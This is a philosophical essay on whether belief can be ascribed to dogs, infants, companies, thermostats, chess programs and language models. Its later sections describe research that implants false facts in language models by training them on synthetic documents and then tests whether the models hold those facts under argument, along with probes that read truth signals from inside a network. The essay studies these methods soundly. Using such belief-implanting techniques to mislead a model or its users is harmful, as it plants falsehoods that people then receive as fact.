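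Davidson's second, stronger claim is that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of belief, which means being able to believe something about a belief. He supports this with an argument from surprise, which the website Notes from the Wired summarises. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, and you are surprised to find none. If you had no belief about the coin, its absence would not have surprised you. According to Davidson, to be surprised you must be aware that what you found differs from what you believed, and that awareness is itself a belief that your earlier belief was false. He allows that a loud bang can startle a creature that has no beliefs. But he thinks anyone with enough beliefs to have any at all must be open to the kind of surprise in the coin example, and must therefore have the concept of belief.

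He adds that this concept requires language. Murphy illustrates the reasoning with monkeys that scream when they see a lion. If one of them, in poor light, reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle, another can notice the mistake. A monkey living alone could also react wrongly, but nothing in its life would give it the idea of a wrong reaction. So the idea of error depends on creatures that respond both to the lion and to one another. Murphy reads the whole paper as a defence of Wittgenstein's remark that we can say a dog expects its master to beat it, but not that it expects him to beat it tomorrow.

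The weak point in Davidson's argument is the step from surprise to a belief about a belief. A person who expects a coin in his pocket and finds none may simply think "There's no coin here after all", which is a thought about the pocket, not about his earlier belief. He has changed his mind, but it isn't obvious that he also had to consider that belief and judge it false. Davidson can reply that without this judgment there is only a change of state, like that of a compass needle. But there is room for a case between the needle and the person who reflects on his errors, such as a creature that searches the other pocket when it doesn't find the coin, without thinking about its own beliefs.

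Research on young children makes Davidson's second claim harder to accept. In a well-known test, a child watches a puppet put chocolate in a cupboard and leave. Someone moves the chocolate to a drawer, and the experimenter asks where the puppet will look for it. Most three-year-olds answer "in the drawer", and many psychologists have concluded that children of this age do not yet understand that a belief can be false. Others think the question confuses the children, who understand more than their answers suggest. If three-year-olds do lack this understanding, Davidson would have to say that a three-year-old who tells us where the chocolate is has no belief about where it is. That seems a good reason to doubt his second claim, but not his first, since three-year-olds know a great deal about things like chocolate and cupboards.

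### The dog under the wrong tree

Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher and friend of Wittgenstein's, described a case in the early 1970s that seems to refute both claims. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves and runs up a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see this and stands with its paws against the oak, barking up into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

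Malcolm distinguished thinking that something is so from having the thought that it is so. We say the dog thinks that the cat is up there, but we wouldn't say that the thought has just struck it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, when Descartes denied that animals think, he seems to have meant thoughts of the second sort, which a person entertains or is suddenly struck by. He could have been right that animals have no such thoughts even if people are also right to say that the dog thinks the cat is up there.

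Davidson answered by asking what the dog believes. The oak may be the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree, or up the tree it climbed last time? We could settle this by asking a person, but we have no way to settle it for the dog, and Davidson doubts that the dog has enough general beliefs about trees for any of its beliefs to be about one. Starzak and Newen say that such arguments assume we can't explain the dog's barking by a belief unless we can say what the belief is. They prefer to treat the states of animals as more or less belief-like.

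Davidson's questions show that our sentence draws finer distinctions than anything in the dog does, but they don't show that the dog has no state to describe. The dog picks out one tree from the others, and if the cat jumps down from the maple, the dog will leave the oak at once. So the dog can be wrong about where the cat is, evidence can correct it, and its wish to catch the cat explains why it is standing there. Saying that oaks make this dog bark would not explain the barking as well.

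### Taking the connections away

The six connections are supposed to belong to the meaning of "believes". We can test this by looking at believers who lack one of them and asking whether its absence needs explaining. The absence alone doesn't settle the matter, because a connection can be conceptual and still fail in a particular case. If someone who believes that it is raining goes out without an umbrella, we want to know why. But if she has no living parents, or was born on another planet, we don't need an explanation of how she can still believe that it is raining.

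The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, a visitor from another planet who becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. We know almost nothing about what goes on inside his head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. Some philosophers hold that he must have the right kind of inner representations to believe anything, and others say that his actual and potential behaviour is enough. Neither group requires a human brain, so having one again looks like a collateral fact.

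A woman who became paralysed this morning and cannot move or speak may still hear rain on the window and believe that it is raining. She takes no umbrella and tells nobody, but we don't hesitate to say that she has the belief, because she would take an umbrella and tell people if she could. It is part of the concept of belief that beliefs would guide action and speech under suitable conditions, while being able to move and speak is a collateral fact.

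A one-year-old makes no assertions because she hasn't learnt to talk, so there is nothing she would say if an obstacle were removed. Yet if she watched her father hide a toy under a cloth and then pulled the cloth away, most parents would say she believed the toy was there. If they are right, belief is connected with assertion only in creatures that have a language. For those creatures the connection is still conceptual, because if a man understands the question and persistently denies that the toy is under the cloth, we have grounds to think he doesn't believe it is. The dog is like the infant in this respect, except that the infant will probably learn to talk.

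Newspapers report that a company believes its merger will go through, although a company has no senses and no brain beyond those of its staff. Its forecasts can be wrong, it can revise them in response to its lawyers' reports, and it spends money based on them. A press release saying, "The merger will go through, but the company does not believe it will" would be about as odd as Moore's sentence. The obvious reply is that only the people in the company believe anything, and that the newspapers are using shorthand for them.

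However, the shorthand does not always match what the people believe. Suppose the merger needs the consent of both a regulator and the shareholders. One of three directors expects both to consent, another expects only the regulator to, and the third expects only the shareholders to. If the board votes separately on whether each will consent, both votes pass two to one, and the board concludes that the merger will go ahead. The company then plans for a merger that two of its three directors expect to fail. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It does not prove that companies have beliefs, since the board may only have adopted a working assumption. But anyone who takes this view has to explain what the assumption lacks that a belief has. They cannot answer that a company is not a single living body unless being one is part of the concept of belief, and nothing in the list so far suggests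 that it is.

The opposite case is someone who has a living body and speaks sincerely. The American philosopher Stephen Stich describes such a person, Mrs T, in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, a chapter of his 1983 book. She worked for his family when he was a child. The murder of President McKinley in 1901 had deeply shocked her as a young woman, and in her sixties she still liked to explain its political effects. Then she began to lose her memory, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. She forgot the difference between the Senate and the House, then who George Washington was. Some weeks before she died, she could still say that McKinley had been assassinated, but she didn't know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what it is to die.

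When Stich asked people whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated, nearly all of them said that she did not. He uses the case against theories that identify a belief by its causal powers alone, meaning what it would do in combination with other states. If the disease erased her other memories and left this one as it was, then its causal powers are intact, because it would again lead her to conclude that McKinley was dead if doctors could restore the rest. Yet she seems to have lost the belief along with the surrounding knowledge. The case supports Davidson's first claim better than any of his own examples, and it shows that sincere assertion is not enough for belief.

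Stich does not think she lost the belief on any particular day. In the next chapter, *A Content Theory of Belief*, he argues that when we say someone believes something, we are saying they are in a state similar to the one that would normally lead us to say it ourselves. Similarity comes in degrees, and which similarities matter depends on what we are interested in. He imagines a row of people, each slightly worse at inference than the one before. We become less willing to describe their beliefs in our own words as we move along the row, but there is no point at which the beliefs stop.

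To show the effect of context, Stich imagines Mrs T in a room where her husband seems to be receiving electric shocks. She can stop them by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated, and a green one if he was not. She rushes to the red one. Stich finds it almost impossible not to say that she does this because she believes that McKinley was assassinated. But she may believe only that the words "McKinley was assassinated" are true, as a child may believe that "E = mc²" is true without knowing what energy is. That belief is enough for her to choose the right button, and it fits the original verdict that she no longer believes that McKinley was assassinated.

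Stich's account is awkward for anyone who wants to settle such questions by pointing to a single difference. He discusses the philosopher John Haugeland's argument that computer programs do not understand the stories they process because they lack a lasting sense of who they are. Stich finds the argument tempting, but he thinks Haugeland reaches this conclusion by choosing stories about embarrassment, guilt and threats to one's self-image, where this difference matters a great deal. We might have reached a different verdict if the stories had been about where a squirrel is.

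### McCarthy's thermostat

In 1979 John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He explained why in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), an article for a wider audience. It quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the control is on a radiator, it will "think" the entire room is hot and make the bed too cold. McCarthy saw no need for the quotation marks around "think". In his view, the thermostat can have only three beliefs, that the room is too hot, too cold, or all right. It doesn't believe, for example, that it is a thermostat.

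McCarthy's main reason is practical. We ascribe beliefs to other people because it helps us understand what they will do and how our actions will affect them, and he thinks the same reason applies to machines. People often know what a machine has registered and what it is for without knowing how it works inside. He predicts what such a machine will do by a principle of rationality, which says that a thing will do what it thinks will achieve its goals. He imagined an automatic teller that handled loans and believed "This person is a good credit risk". The bank's lending program is close to this.

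McCarthy also answers the demand for definitions by comparing belief and desire to the electron. Physicists fit a whole theory to their experiments, and "electron" is a term in that theory rather than something they define by itself. Belief and desire, in his view, are terms of the same kind. Saying that a dog wants to go out is connected with what the dog has done, predictions of its next movement, and facts about its nerves, but it isn't shorthand for any of these. In his *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) he adds that such concepts make sense only within approximate theories. We have to improvise when we apply them beyond the range of those theories, but that doesn't show that they were meaningless in their ordinary use.

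McCarthy admits that nobody would need the concept of belief if there were only thermostats in the world. But he points out that nobody would need the concept of number if there were only zero and one, and we still count them as numbers. This comparison is of limited help, because mathematicians can state the rules that zero and one share with the other numbers, such as that adding zero to a number leaves it unchanged, while what a thermostat shares with Anna is the point in dispute. McCarthy even doubts that ascribing beliefs always requires ascribing goals, so he would drop a connection that still holds for the dog.

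Searle rejected McCarthy's claim that thermostats have beliefs in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the 1980 paper that contains the Chinese room argument. He pointed out that accepting the claim means accepting that a piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as our spouses and children, and that telephones, adding machines and light switches have them too. Searle argued that the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and such devices do not. A theory that credits thermostats with beliefs fails to draw the distinction it was meant to explain, and is therefore false. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic, rational or superstitious, and that a thermostat's state can be none of these.

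This argument depends on agreement about the thermostat, and McCarthy did not agree. Judgments that seem clear can be mistaken, as when people thought whales were fish. McCarthy also says that the mental qualities of present machines are not the same as ours, so he is not committed to everything that Searle finds absurd. The case of Mrs T supports Searle better because it doesn't begin from a verdict about machines. She lost her belief about McKinley when she no longer knew anything about assassination or death. If she lost it because it was isolated from other beliefs, it is hard to see how the thermostat, which has never known anything about rooms or heat, could have a belief.

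Searle, then, thinks the sentence about the thermostat is false. His complaint can also support the change-of-subject objection. If people like McCarthy use "believes" so that it applies to thermostats, the word no longer distinguishes Anna from the light switch, and what they say may be true, but of something other than belief.

### The intentional stance

Dennett is the philosopher who did most to defend such talk. In *True Believers* he distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its constitution and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out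 which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

This strategy works for people nearly all the time. It also works for other mammals, which is how trappers design better traps, and for some machines. For example, we can predict that a chess computer will not take your knight, because it knows that it would lose its rook a few moves later and doesn't want to. According to Dennett, being a believer is just being a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity.

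The definition seems to apply to far too many things. We could suppose that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict correctly that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and invented the beliefs to fit. The strategy must let us predict something that we could not easily have predicted without it.

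He denies that this makes belief depend on who is looking. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street, and so predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he dials to order 500 shares. The stockbroker could have ordered the shares in countless other ways, by other movements or another person's voice, with the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they miss a pattern that exists whether or not they notice it.

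An objector can accept the pattern and deny that it amounts to belief. Davidson describes an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and can explain the course of one only by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. He says the observer is justified but wrong. Dennett can answer that the missile is a very poor example of a believer, and he says much the same of the thermostat. It has no concept of heat or of a boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. But if engineers gave it eyes that recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel, each addition would make it harder to connect the device to anything other than heating a house. Dennett thinks we could eventually say that it has beliefs about heat and about this particular room. The additions give the thermostat sources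 of evidence, other beliefs and things to do, so he relies on three of the six connections after all.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett reports a conversation with the designer of a chess program, who criticised a rival program by saying that "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet the rival program contained no statement, in any code, that the queen should come out early. Perhaps its programmer had made it favour positions in which its pieces attack many squares, and the queen attacks more squares than any other piece. Dennett concludes that a belief need not correspond to a stored sentence. That seems right about people too, since we believe that elephants don't wear pyjamas, though few of us have ever stored that sentence.

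But the example shows a difference between a belief and a habit. A human player might bring her queen out early because she thinks it is good play, or she might know it is bad play and do it out of impatience. Either way, we could chase her queen around the board. To find out which it is, we could ask her, or show her games in which an early queen was lost and see whether she changed her mind. Suppose the program, like most of its time, does not learn from its games. We can't ask it anything, and losing its queen repeatedly doesn't change how it plays. We can use the designer's remark to predict what the program will do, but nothing the program does would show that it has a belief about queens rather than just a tendency to move them early.

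### How many connections belief needs

The table shows which of the six connections hold in each case. All six hold for an adult who says it is raining and picks up an umbrella.

| Case | True or false | Evidence | Action with desires | Other beliefs | Sincere assertion | Own standpoint | Is it a belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed woman: it is raining | yes | yes | blocked | yes | blocked | yes | yes |
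| One-year-old: the toy is under the cloth | yes | yes | yes | few | no | doubtful | most people say yes |
| Dog: the cat is up the oak | yes | yes | yes | few | no | doubtful | most people say yes |
| Company: the merger will go through | yes | through its staff | yes | yes | through its officers | through its officers | disputed |
| Mrs T: McKinley was assassinated | her words are true | no | only by matching words | no | yes | in part | most people say no |
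| Thermostat: the room is too cold | on our reading | temperature only | one switch | no | no | no | disputed |
| Chess program: the queen should come out early | on our reading | no | within the game | a few, about chess | no | no | disputed |

The number of connections does not determine whether something has a belief. Mrs T and the dog each keep about half of them, yet most people grant the belief to the dog and deny it to her. The dog lacks the connections that depend on language. Mrs T still has those, but she can no longer use what she says, learn that it was false or draw a conclusion from it. A critic of machine belief therefore has to say which connections lapse and whether the others still work together, as the dog's do when it sees the cat in the maple and runs to that tree.

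The cases also suggest that there is no sharp line between having beliefs and lacking them. Mrs T declined gradually, and Dennett's improved thermostat gains its connections one at a time. Some ascriptions are still better than others, just as some men are clearly bald even though no sharp line separates bald men from hairy ones. The simple thermostat is a bad candidate on almost any weighting of the columns. The chess program is not much better, since its tendency to move the queen guides its play but never responds to evidence. Davidson would require much more of a believer and exclude the dog and the infant as well. If he were right that every believer needs the concept of belief, the own-standpoint column would outweigh all the others. But the argument from surprise does not establish that requirement, and the three-year-olds count against it.

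## Whether language models keep the connections of belief

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, compares two short conversations. Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might now say that Bob and BOT both knew it. Shanahan asks whether "know" has the same sense in both cases.

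Shanahan separates the language model from the program around it. The bare model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. After "The country to the south of Rwanda is", the most likely continuation is "Burundi". But knowing that this word is likely to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. "Little" is likely to come after "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. Shanahan therefore thinks it is a category mistake to say that the bare model knows any geography. He doesn't think it is a category mistake to say this of BOT, but he thinks that BOT has no beliefs either, properly speaking.

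Shanahan's main reason is that something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them in response to evidence from that world. Bob could look at a map, ask someone who has been to Rwanda, or argue the matter out with Alice, and any of these might change his mind. BOT can only produce more text, so by this standard it has no beliefs about the world.

Shanahan also wrote that a bare model doesn't "really" know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that this confuses the goal of a system's training with the way the system achieves it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, and we keep track of the truth in many matters as a by-product. Similarly, people mostly write true things about where countries are, so a network that kept track of this would be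 better at predicting what people write. Whether any network does so is an empirical question, and Shanahan had no good reason to say in 2022 that no internal mechanism could be sensitive to truth.

In a later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that his claim that language models don't literally have beliefs was about the use of words. He meant that it isn't always appropriate to apply "belief" to what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing. He now describes a series of systems, from the bare model through chatbots to robots, and thinks the word needs fewer caveats at each step. He thinks it applies naturally when, for example, someone asks whether a pot is full of water and another person walks over, looks in, and comes back with the answer, which a simple chatbot can't do. His position is milder than the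 objection's third premise, because a word that needs caveats may still express its usual concept.

### Systems that can look things up

Many current systems can do more than BOT. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe an agent as a language model plus a "harness", which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools it selects, stores what has happened and feeds the results back in. Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a program. The agent outputs that the fault is in the date function, rewrites the function and runs a test. When the test fails, the agent outputs that the fault must be somewhere else and opens another file. It has revised its output because of something that happened in the world, in pursuit of a goal the user gave it.

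Shanahan considered early versions of such systems in 2022 and still advised caution. He wrote that a program checking Wikipedia would differ from Alice checking it, because Alice is a language-using animal who shares a world and an evolutionary heritage with other speakers. But Rudolfo, the tax lawyer from another planet, doesn't share that heritage either, so sharing it seems to be a collateral fact about believers. Shanahan's requirement that a believer be able to respond to evidence is more plausibly part of the concept, and the agent repairing the program meets it at least in part.

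Two of Shanahan's other points still hold. The bare network remains passive, however useful it is as a component, and a model may give the right word for the wrong reason. He gives the example of a model that labels a photograph "dog" because it shows a kennel. Access to evidence is worth little if the system responds to something that often accompanies the thing it describes, rather than to the thing itself. Each system has to be tested separately for this fault.

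### Predicting choices from a belief

Beliefs guide action together with desires. If a model has a belief, we should be able to infer it from some of the model's responses and use it to predict others. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested nine models in this way. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three domains. The cases were patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and social science experiments in which one of two conditions would produce the higher average.

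Each model gave 16 responses to each case. Three were estimates of how likely the disease (or its counterpart) was, and thirteen were choices, such as whether to test the patient. Twelve of the choices came with explicit terms, stated in three ways. In one version, the model should act if the probability was above a third. In another, missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm. In the third, acting was a bet that won two points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. These terms are equivalent, because if the probability of illness is p, acting gains 2p and loses 1 − p on average, so it comes out ahead when p is above 1/3. Smolin and Wilder also used higher stakes, which lowered the threshold to 20, 10 or 5 per cent.

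They then asked whether a single number for each case, z, could account for all 16 responses. Without restrictions one always could, since a number with enough decimal places can encode any behaviour. They therefore required z to work as a degree of belief would. The log-odds that the model acts had to equal a + b × (the log-odds of z), with b positive, so that a higher z always makes acting more likely. The values of a and b could differ between questions but not between patients.

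This worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder could predict a model's choices using a z inferred only from what it had said about probabilities, and could predict what it said about probabilities using a z inferred from its choices. The predictions put between 80 and 95 per cent of pairs of responses in the right order, where guessing would get half of them right. They stayed accurate for ways of stating the terms, and for whole domains, that had not been used to fit the formula. The predictions were much less accurate for the weaker models.

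The design also tests whether rewording a question changes a model's decisions. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would act when the question was framed as a bet, although the payoffs were the same. This effect was mostly absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plotted. People show framing effects too, so a small one would have been little evidence against belief.

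The bank's lending program would pass a crude version of this test, since its one number, 0.31, perfectly predicts that it will refuse the loan. But nobody can ask the program to bet on the applicant, or tell it that a wrong refusal is four times as bad as a default. In the capable models, one state seems to guide many kinds of response under terms that vary from question to question, as a belief does. The questions supplied the desires, however. If a model tests the patient when told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, that doesn't show that it cares about either. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

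For the best models, the answer to a single request for a probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. We can therefore use a capable model's own report about the patient to predict what it will do, much as Anna's husband can use her answer about the weather to predict whether she will take an umbrella.

### Whether the answers fit together

Beliefs also have to fit with one another. Suppose someone thinks that a rail strike has a 30 per cent chance of happening, and that the train has a 90 per cent chance of being late if there is a strike and a 20 per cent chance if there isn't. By the law of total probability, the overall chance that the train will be late is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41 per cent, so a person who put it at 70 per cent would be making a mistake. *Latent Coherence* (2026) compares how well the estimates of seven of the most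 advanced models obey this law and finds that their coherence varies about 4.5-fold. Persistent failures occurred on particular questions, regardless of how long the model reasoned, and tended to accompany factually wrong answers.

That last finding matters because coherence alone is easy to achieve. *JevBench* (2026), another test of coherence, includes a reference model that ignores its input and spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. It gives each answer to a yes-or-no question 50 per cent, however the question is worded. It scored 89.4 for coherence, although its answers were no better than chance. Flattening any model's probabilities towards an even spread can also raise its score, which leaves its most probable answer the same but makes the probabilities less informative. Among the real models, however, those with more accurate probabilities also tended to be more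 coherent, so their coherence was not merely the result of uninformative answers.

Mrs T could still say that McKinley had been assassinated after she had lost the surrounding beliefs, which suggests checking whether language models keep the connections between beliefs. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the strength of an individual belief from its stability within a system of beliefs. It finds little exact coherence in the models it examines, but their probabilities generally need only modest adjustments to become coherent. Hardly any human being would meet a standard of exact coherence, so it is too much to ask of a model. The results indicate that language models are very unlike Mrs T on questions of fact, though some resemble her much more than others do.

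### Evidence and pressure

It is hard to study how a model's supposed beliefs respond to evidence when nobody knows exactly which texts produced them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Believe It or Not* by implanting false claims in models and observing what the models did with them. They used 24 claims of varying plausibility, such as that a golfer had turned down a contract, that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane, and that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024.

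Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting a claim in a language model. The simplest was to put a persuasive text in the prompt, and the second was to edit the parts of the network associated with the fact. For the third, another model wrote 40,000 documents (news articles, textbook passages, research papers) that presupposed the claim. They then trained the first model further on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

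One of the claims was that people normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. As a test of how far the claim had spread, the models had to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens. None of these tasks mentions the baking temperature. Models trained on the documents used the false temperature in such tasks, as did models given the claim in the prompt. Editing the network to insert the claim mostly failed to produce this effect.

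Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would keep a false claim when challenged. In one test, they told the models that their training had included a falsehood and that they should answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued with them over four turns, pointing out contradictions that followed from the claim. Models that had only been prompted with the claim often gave it up, while those trained on the documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning also made little difference. But claims that contradict basic science were fragile. One model used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, yet it identified the law as the mistake when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. A person who did this would puzzle us, and we might say that she had learnt the formula without believing it.

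Slocum and colleagues count resistance to argument as a sign of deep belief. That is reasonable if the alternative is to drop a claim as soon as somebody objects. But the second model in the debate was right and gave good reasons. Someone who still insisted on 450 °F after hearing them would have a belief that had lost some of its connection with evidence, like the jealous husband's. A model would show that the connection holds by giving way to good reasons and standing firm when someone merely repeats an objection. The debate does not separate these two cases, because the second model both argued and persisted.

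A further difficulty is that Slocum and colleagues define the depth of an implanted belief as how closely it resembles what the model learnt in its original training. Their results show that a model can treat a false baking temperature much as it treats the boiling point of water. This comparison cannot establish whether the model believes that water boils at 100 °C in the sense that a cook does, which is the question the objection raises.

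Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to act on any claim placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of different claims, each preceded by the claim itself, and then tested it on new claims. When asked simple questions, it acted on the new claims in 86 per cent of its responses after training on 10,000 claims, compared with 9 per cent before. They counted a response as acting on a claim only if it did not mention the prompt as its source. This may be too strict, since people often say where they learnt the things they believe. However, someone who doubted a claim would also say "the provided facts say that it is so".

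They also applied social pressure by having a user ask whether the model was sure and then say that authoritative sources contradicted it. The new model kept its claim more often than the original model with the claim only in its prompt, but less often than models that had trained on documents about that one claim. Here, too, only part of the pressure gives a reason to change one's mind, since the verdict of authoritative sources is such a reason but the question "Are you sure?" is not.

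In a final stage of training, Sutradhar and Roger rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt, and its scores rose further. They warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because a model can learn to score well on a measure of belief without coming to believe anything. When they say a model believes a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does. This definition is harmless for their purposes, but a newspaper that reported their results without it would make a stronger claim than they did.

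### Looking inside the network

Nobody can ask a language model to step out of its role and say what it really believes, so some researchers have looked for an answer inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein explain why the usual ways of eliciting beliefs do not help. To find out how likely someone thinks rain is, we can ask her for a probability x and promise to pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who thinks that rain is 70 per cent likely can expect 79 cents if she says 0.7, but only 70 cents if she claims to be certain, so she can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. A language model can't receive the money, and it isn't clear that it would want it. But researchers can read every number inside the network, change some of them, and observe how its output changes.

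Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** the state should mostly mark true sentences as true and false ones as false, at least where we can expect the model to know.
- **Coherence:** what it marks as true should fit together, so that it doesn't mark both a sentence and its denial as true.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of state should mark truth in every subject, in geography as well as in cookery.
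- **Use:** the model should rely on the state in producing its output.

All four criteria can be met to different degrees. The criterion of use excludes a state that correlates with truth but has no effect, like a dashboard light that doesn't affect the engine. Researchers can test for use by altering the state and seeing whether the model's answers change.

The usual tool for finding such states is a probe, a small program that uses numbers from inside the network to classify the sentence being processed as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described one in their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. Herrmann and Levinstein judged in 2024 that the probes of that period had failed because they did not look for the right thing. Later probes did better on at least one standard. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on 200 true and false statements and confirmed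 that it also worked on other collections of simple statements.

This probe usually classified the implanted false claim as true and the truth it had replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that had appeared only in the prompt, and the models often gave those up under pressure. So a probe can classify a claim as true even when the model doesn't hold it as durably as a belief. When Slocum and colleagues trained stricter probes to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, the probes identified most of the falsehoods and missed only the most plausible ones. They caution that these probes may be detecting something else about the documents, such as their unusual style, rather than the model's disbelief.

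Researchers train probes on true sentences because they don't yet know which sentences the model believes. A probe may therefore respond to how likely or coherent a sentence is instead of to whether the model believes it. This means that probes can't easily settle whether a model believes what it says, as *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges in discussing its own. In Bennett and Hacker's terms, a pattern in the network could be only a symptom of belief, not a criterion for it. Probes can strengthen a case for belief that already rests on behaviour, for instance by finding signs that a model which asserts one thing believes another, but they can't establish whether the behaviour was a reason to speak of belief in the first place.

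### Using the connections to argue for belief

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use the connections between concepts to argue against the objection. They start from ordinary descriptions of what systems like ChatGPT do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and insist that these descriptions are literally true. They then add that answering implies knowing, knowing implies believing, and acting implies intending. On this view, if ChatGPT tells a traveller which platform her train leaves from, it has answered her question, so it knows the platform and therefore has a belief about it. Cappelen and Dever conclude that such systems have beliefs, desires, intentions and understanding. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

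Cappelen and Dever accept the first premise of the objection and use it against the conclusion. Mays complained that Turing had redefined only "thinking" and kept the words around it. Cappelen and Dever can argue from the same observation that a critic who says the machine answers questions, gives advice and corrects itself can't then withhold "believes", because the meanings of these words are connected. The critic must either grant that the machine has beliefs or take back much of what everyone says about these systems.

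Someone can answer a question correctly without knowing the answer, as when a pupil guesses that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Cappelen and Dever therefore need a weaker claim, perhaps that regularly giving correct answers to a wide range of questions is good evidence of knowledge. This would probably suit them, since they describe their approach as evidential.

A critic can object earlier in the argument, by denying that the model answers in the usual sense. The timetable on the station wall also answers the traveller's question, and nobody thinks that it knows anything. It answers only in the sense that she can find out from it what she wanted to know. The clerk answers by saying something to her with the intention of telling her. Shanahan makes this point about BOT, which has no idea that anyone has asked it a question. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025)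 argues more generally that language models lack both the intention to communicate and implicit beliefs about what words mean. When someone asks a woman called Sita about Jackson Heights and NYU, her thought contains concepts of those places, which correspond to the names. A language model converts the names into lists of numbers and computes which token is likely to come next.

This contrast is between two levels of description. An account of Sita's neurons would not mention Jackson Heights either. The question is whether the model can also be truly described at the level of thoughts, and its arithmetic does not rule that out. The critic may also be arguing in a circle. If his reason for denying that the model answers is that it has no beliefs or intentions, he can't use that denial to show that it has no beliefs.

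Cappelen and Dever must still show that a chatbot's answers are more like the clerk's than the timetable's. They can point out that the chatbot takes account of what the traveller has already said, notices that she has confused two stations, and admits a mistake when she shows it her ticket. The timetable does none of this. Their argument then depends on the abilities that the experiments measure, and it is strongest for the models that use them most consistently.

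### Arguments from failure and from training

People who think language models have no minds often cite the mistakes the models make. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, call this the robustness strategy. They compare it with the case of a pupil who does well in her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance in other teachers' tests. The tutor will suspect she memorised the answers. Likewise, if a model solves a problem and then fails when someone changes an irrelevant detail, we have less reason to think it understood the problem.

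Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but doubt that it establishes much, because a failure may have another explanation. Language models used to have trouble counting the letter r in "strawberry". The network received the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and had no direct access to the letters. This failure is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People also make systematic mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, although they know that it was Noah. We don't conclude that they have no beliefs about the Bible. Early language models often made the same mistake.

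The other strategy, which Grzankowski and colleagues call etiological, appeals to where the behaviour comes from. Engineers trained the model to imitate text by people who had beliefs, so we would expect it to sound as if it had beliefs whether or not it has any. Grzankowski and colleagues find that neither strategy decisively refutes the claim that language models have minds. They recommend ascribing mental states to the models unless there is some reason not to, provided that the states can be understood in undemanding terms. They include knowledge, belief and desire among these states, but advise more caution about conscious experience.

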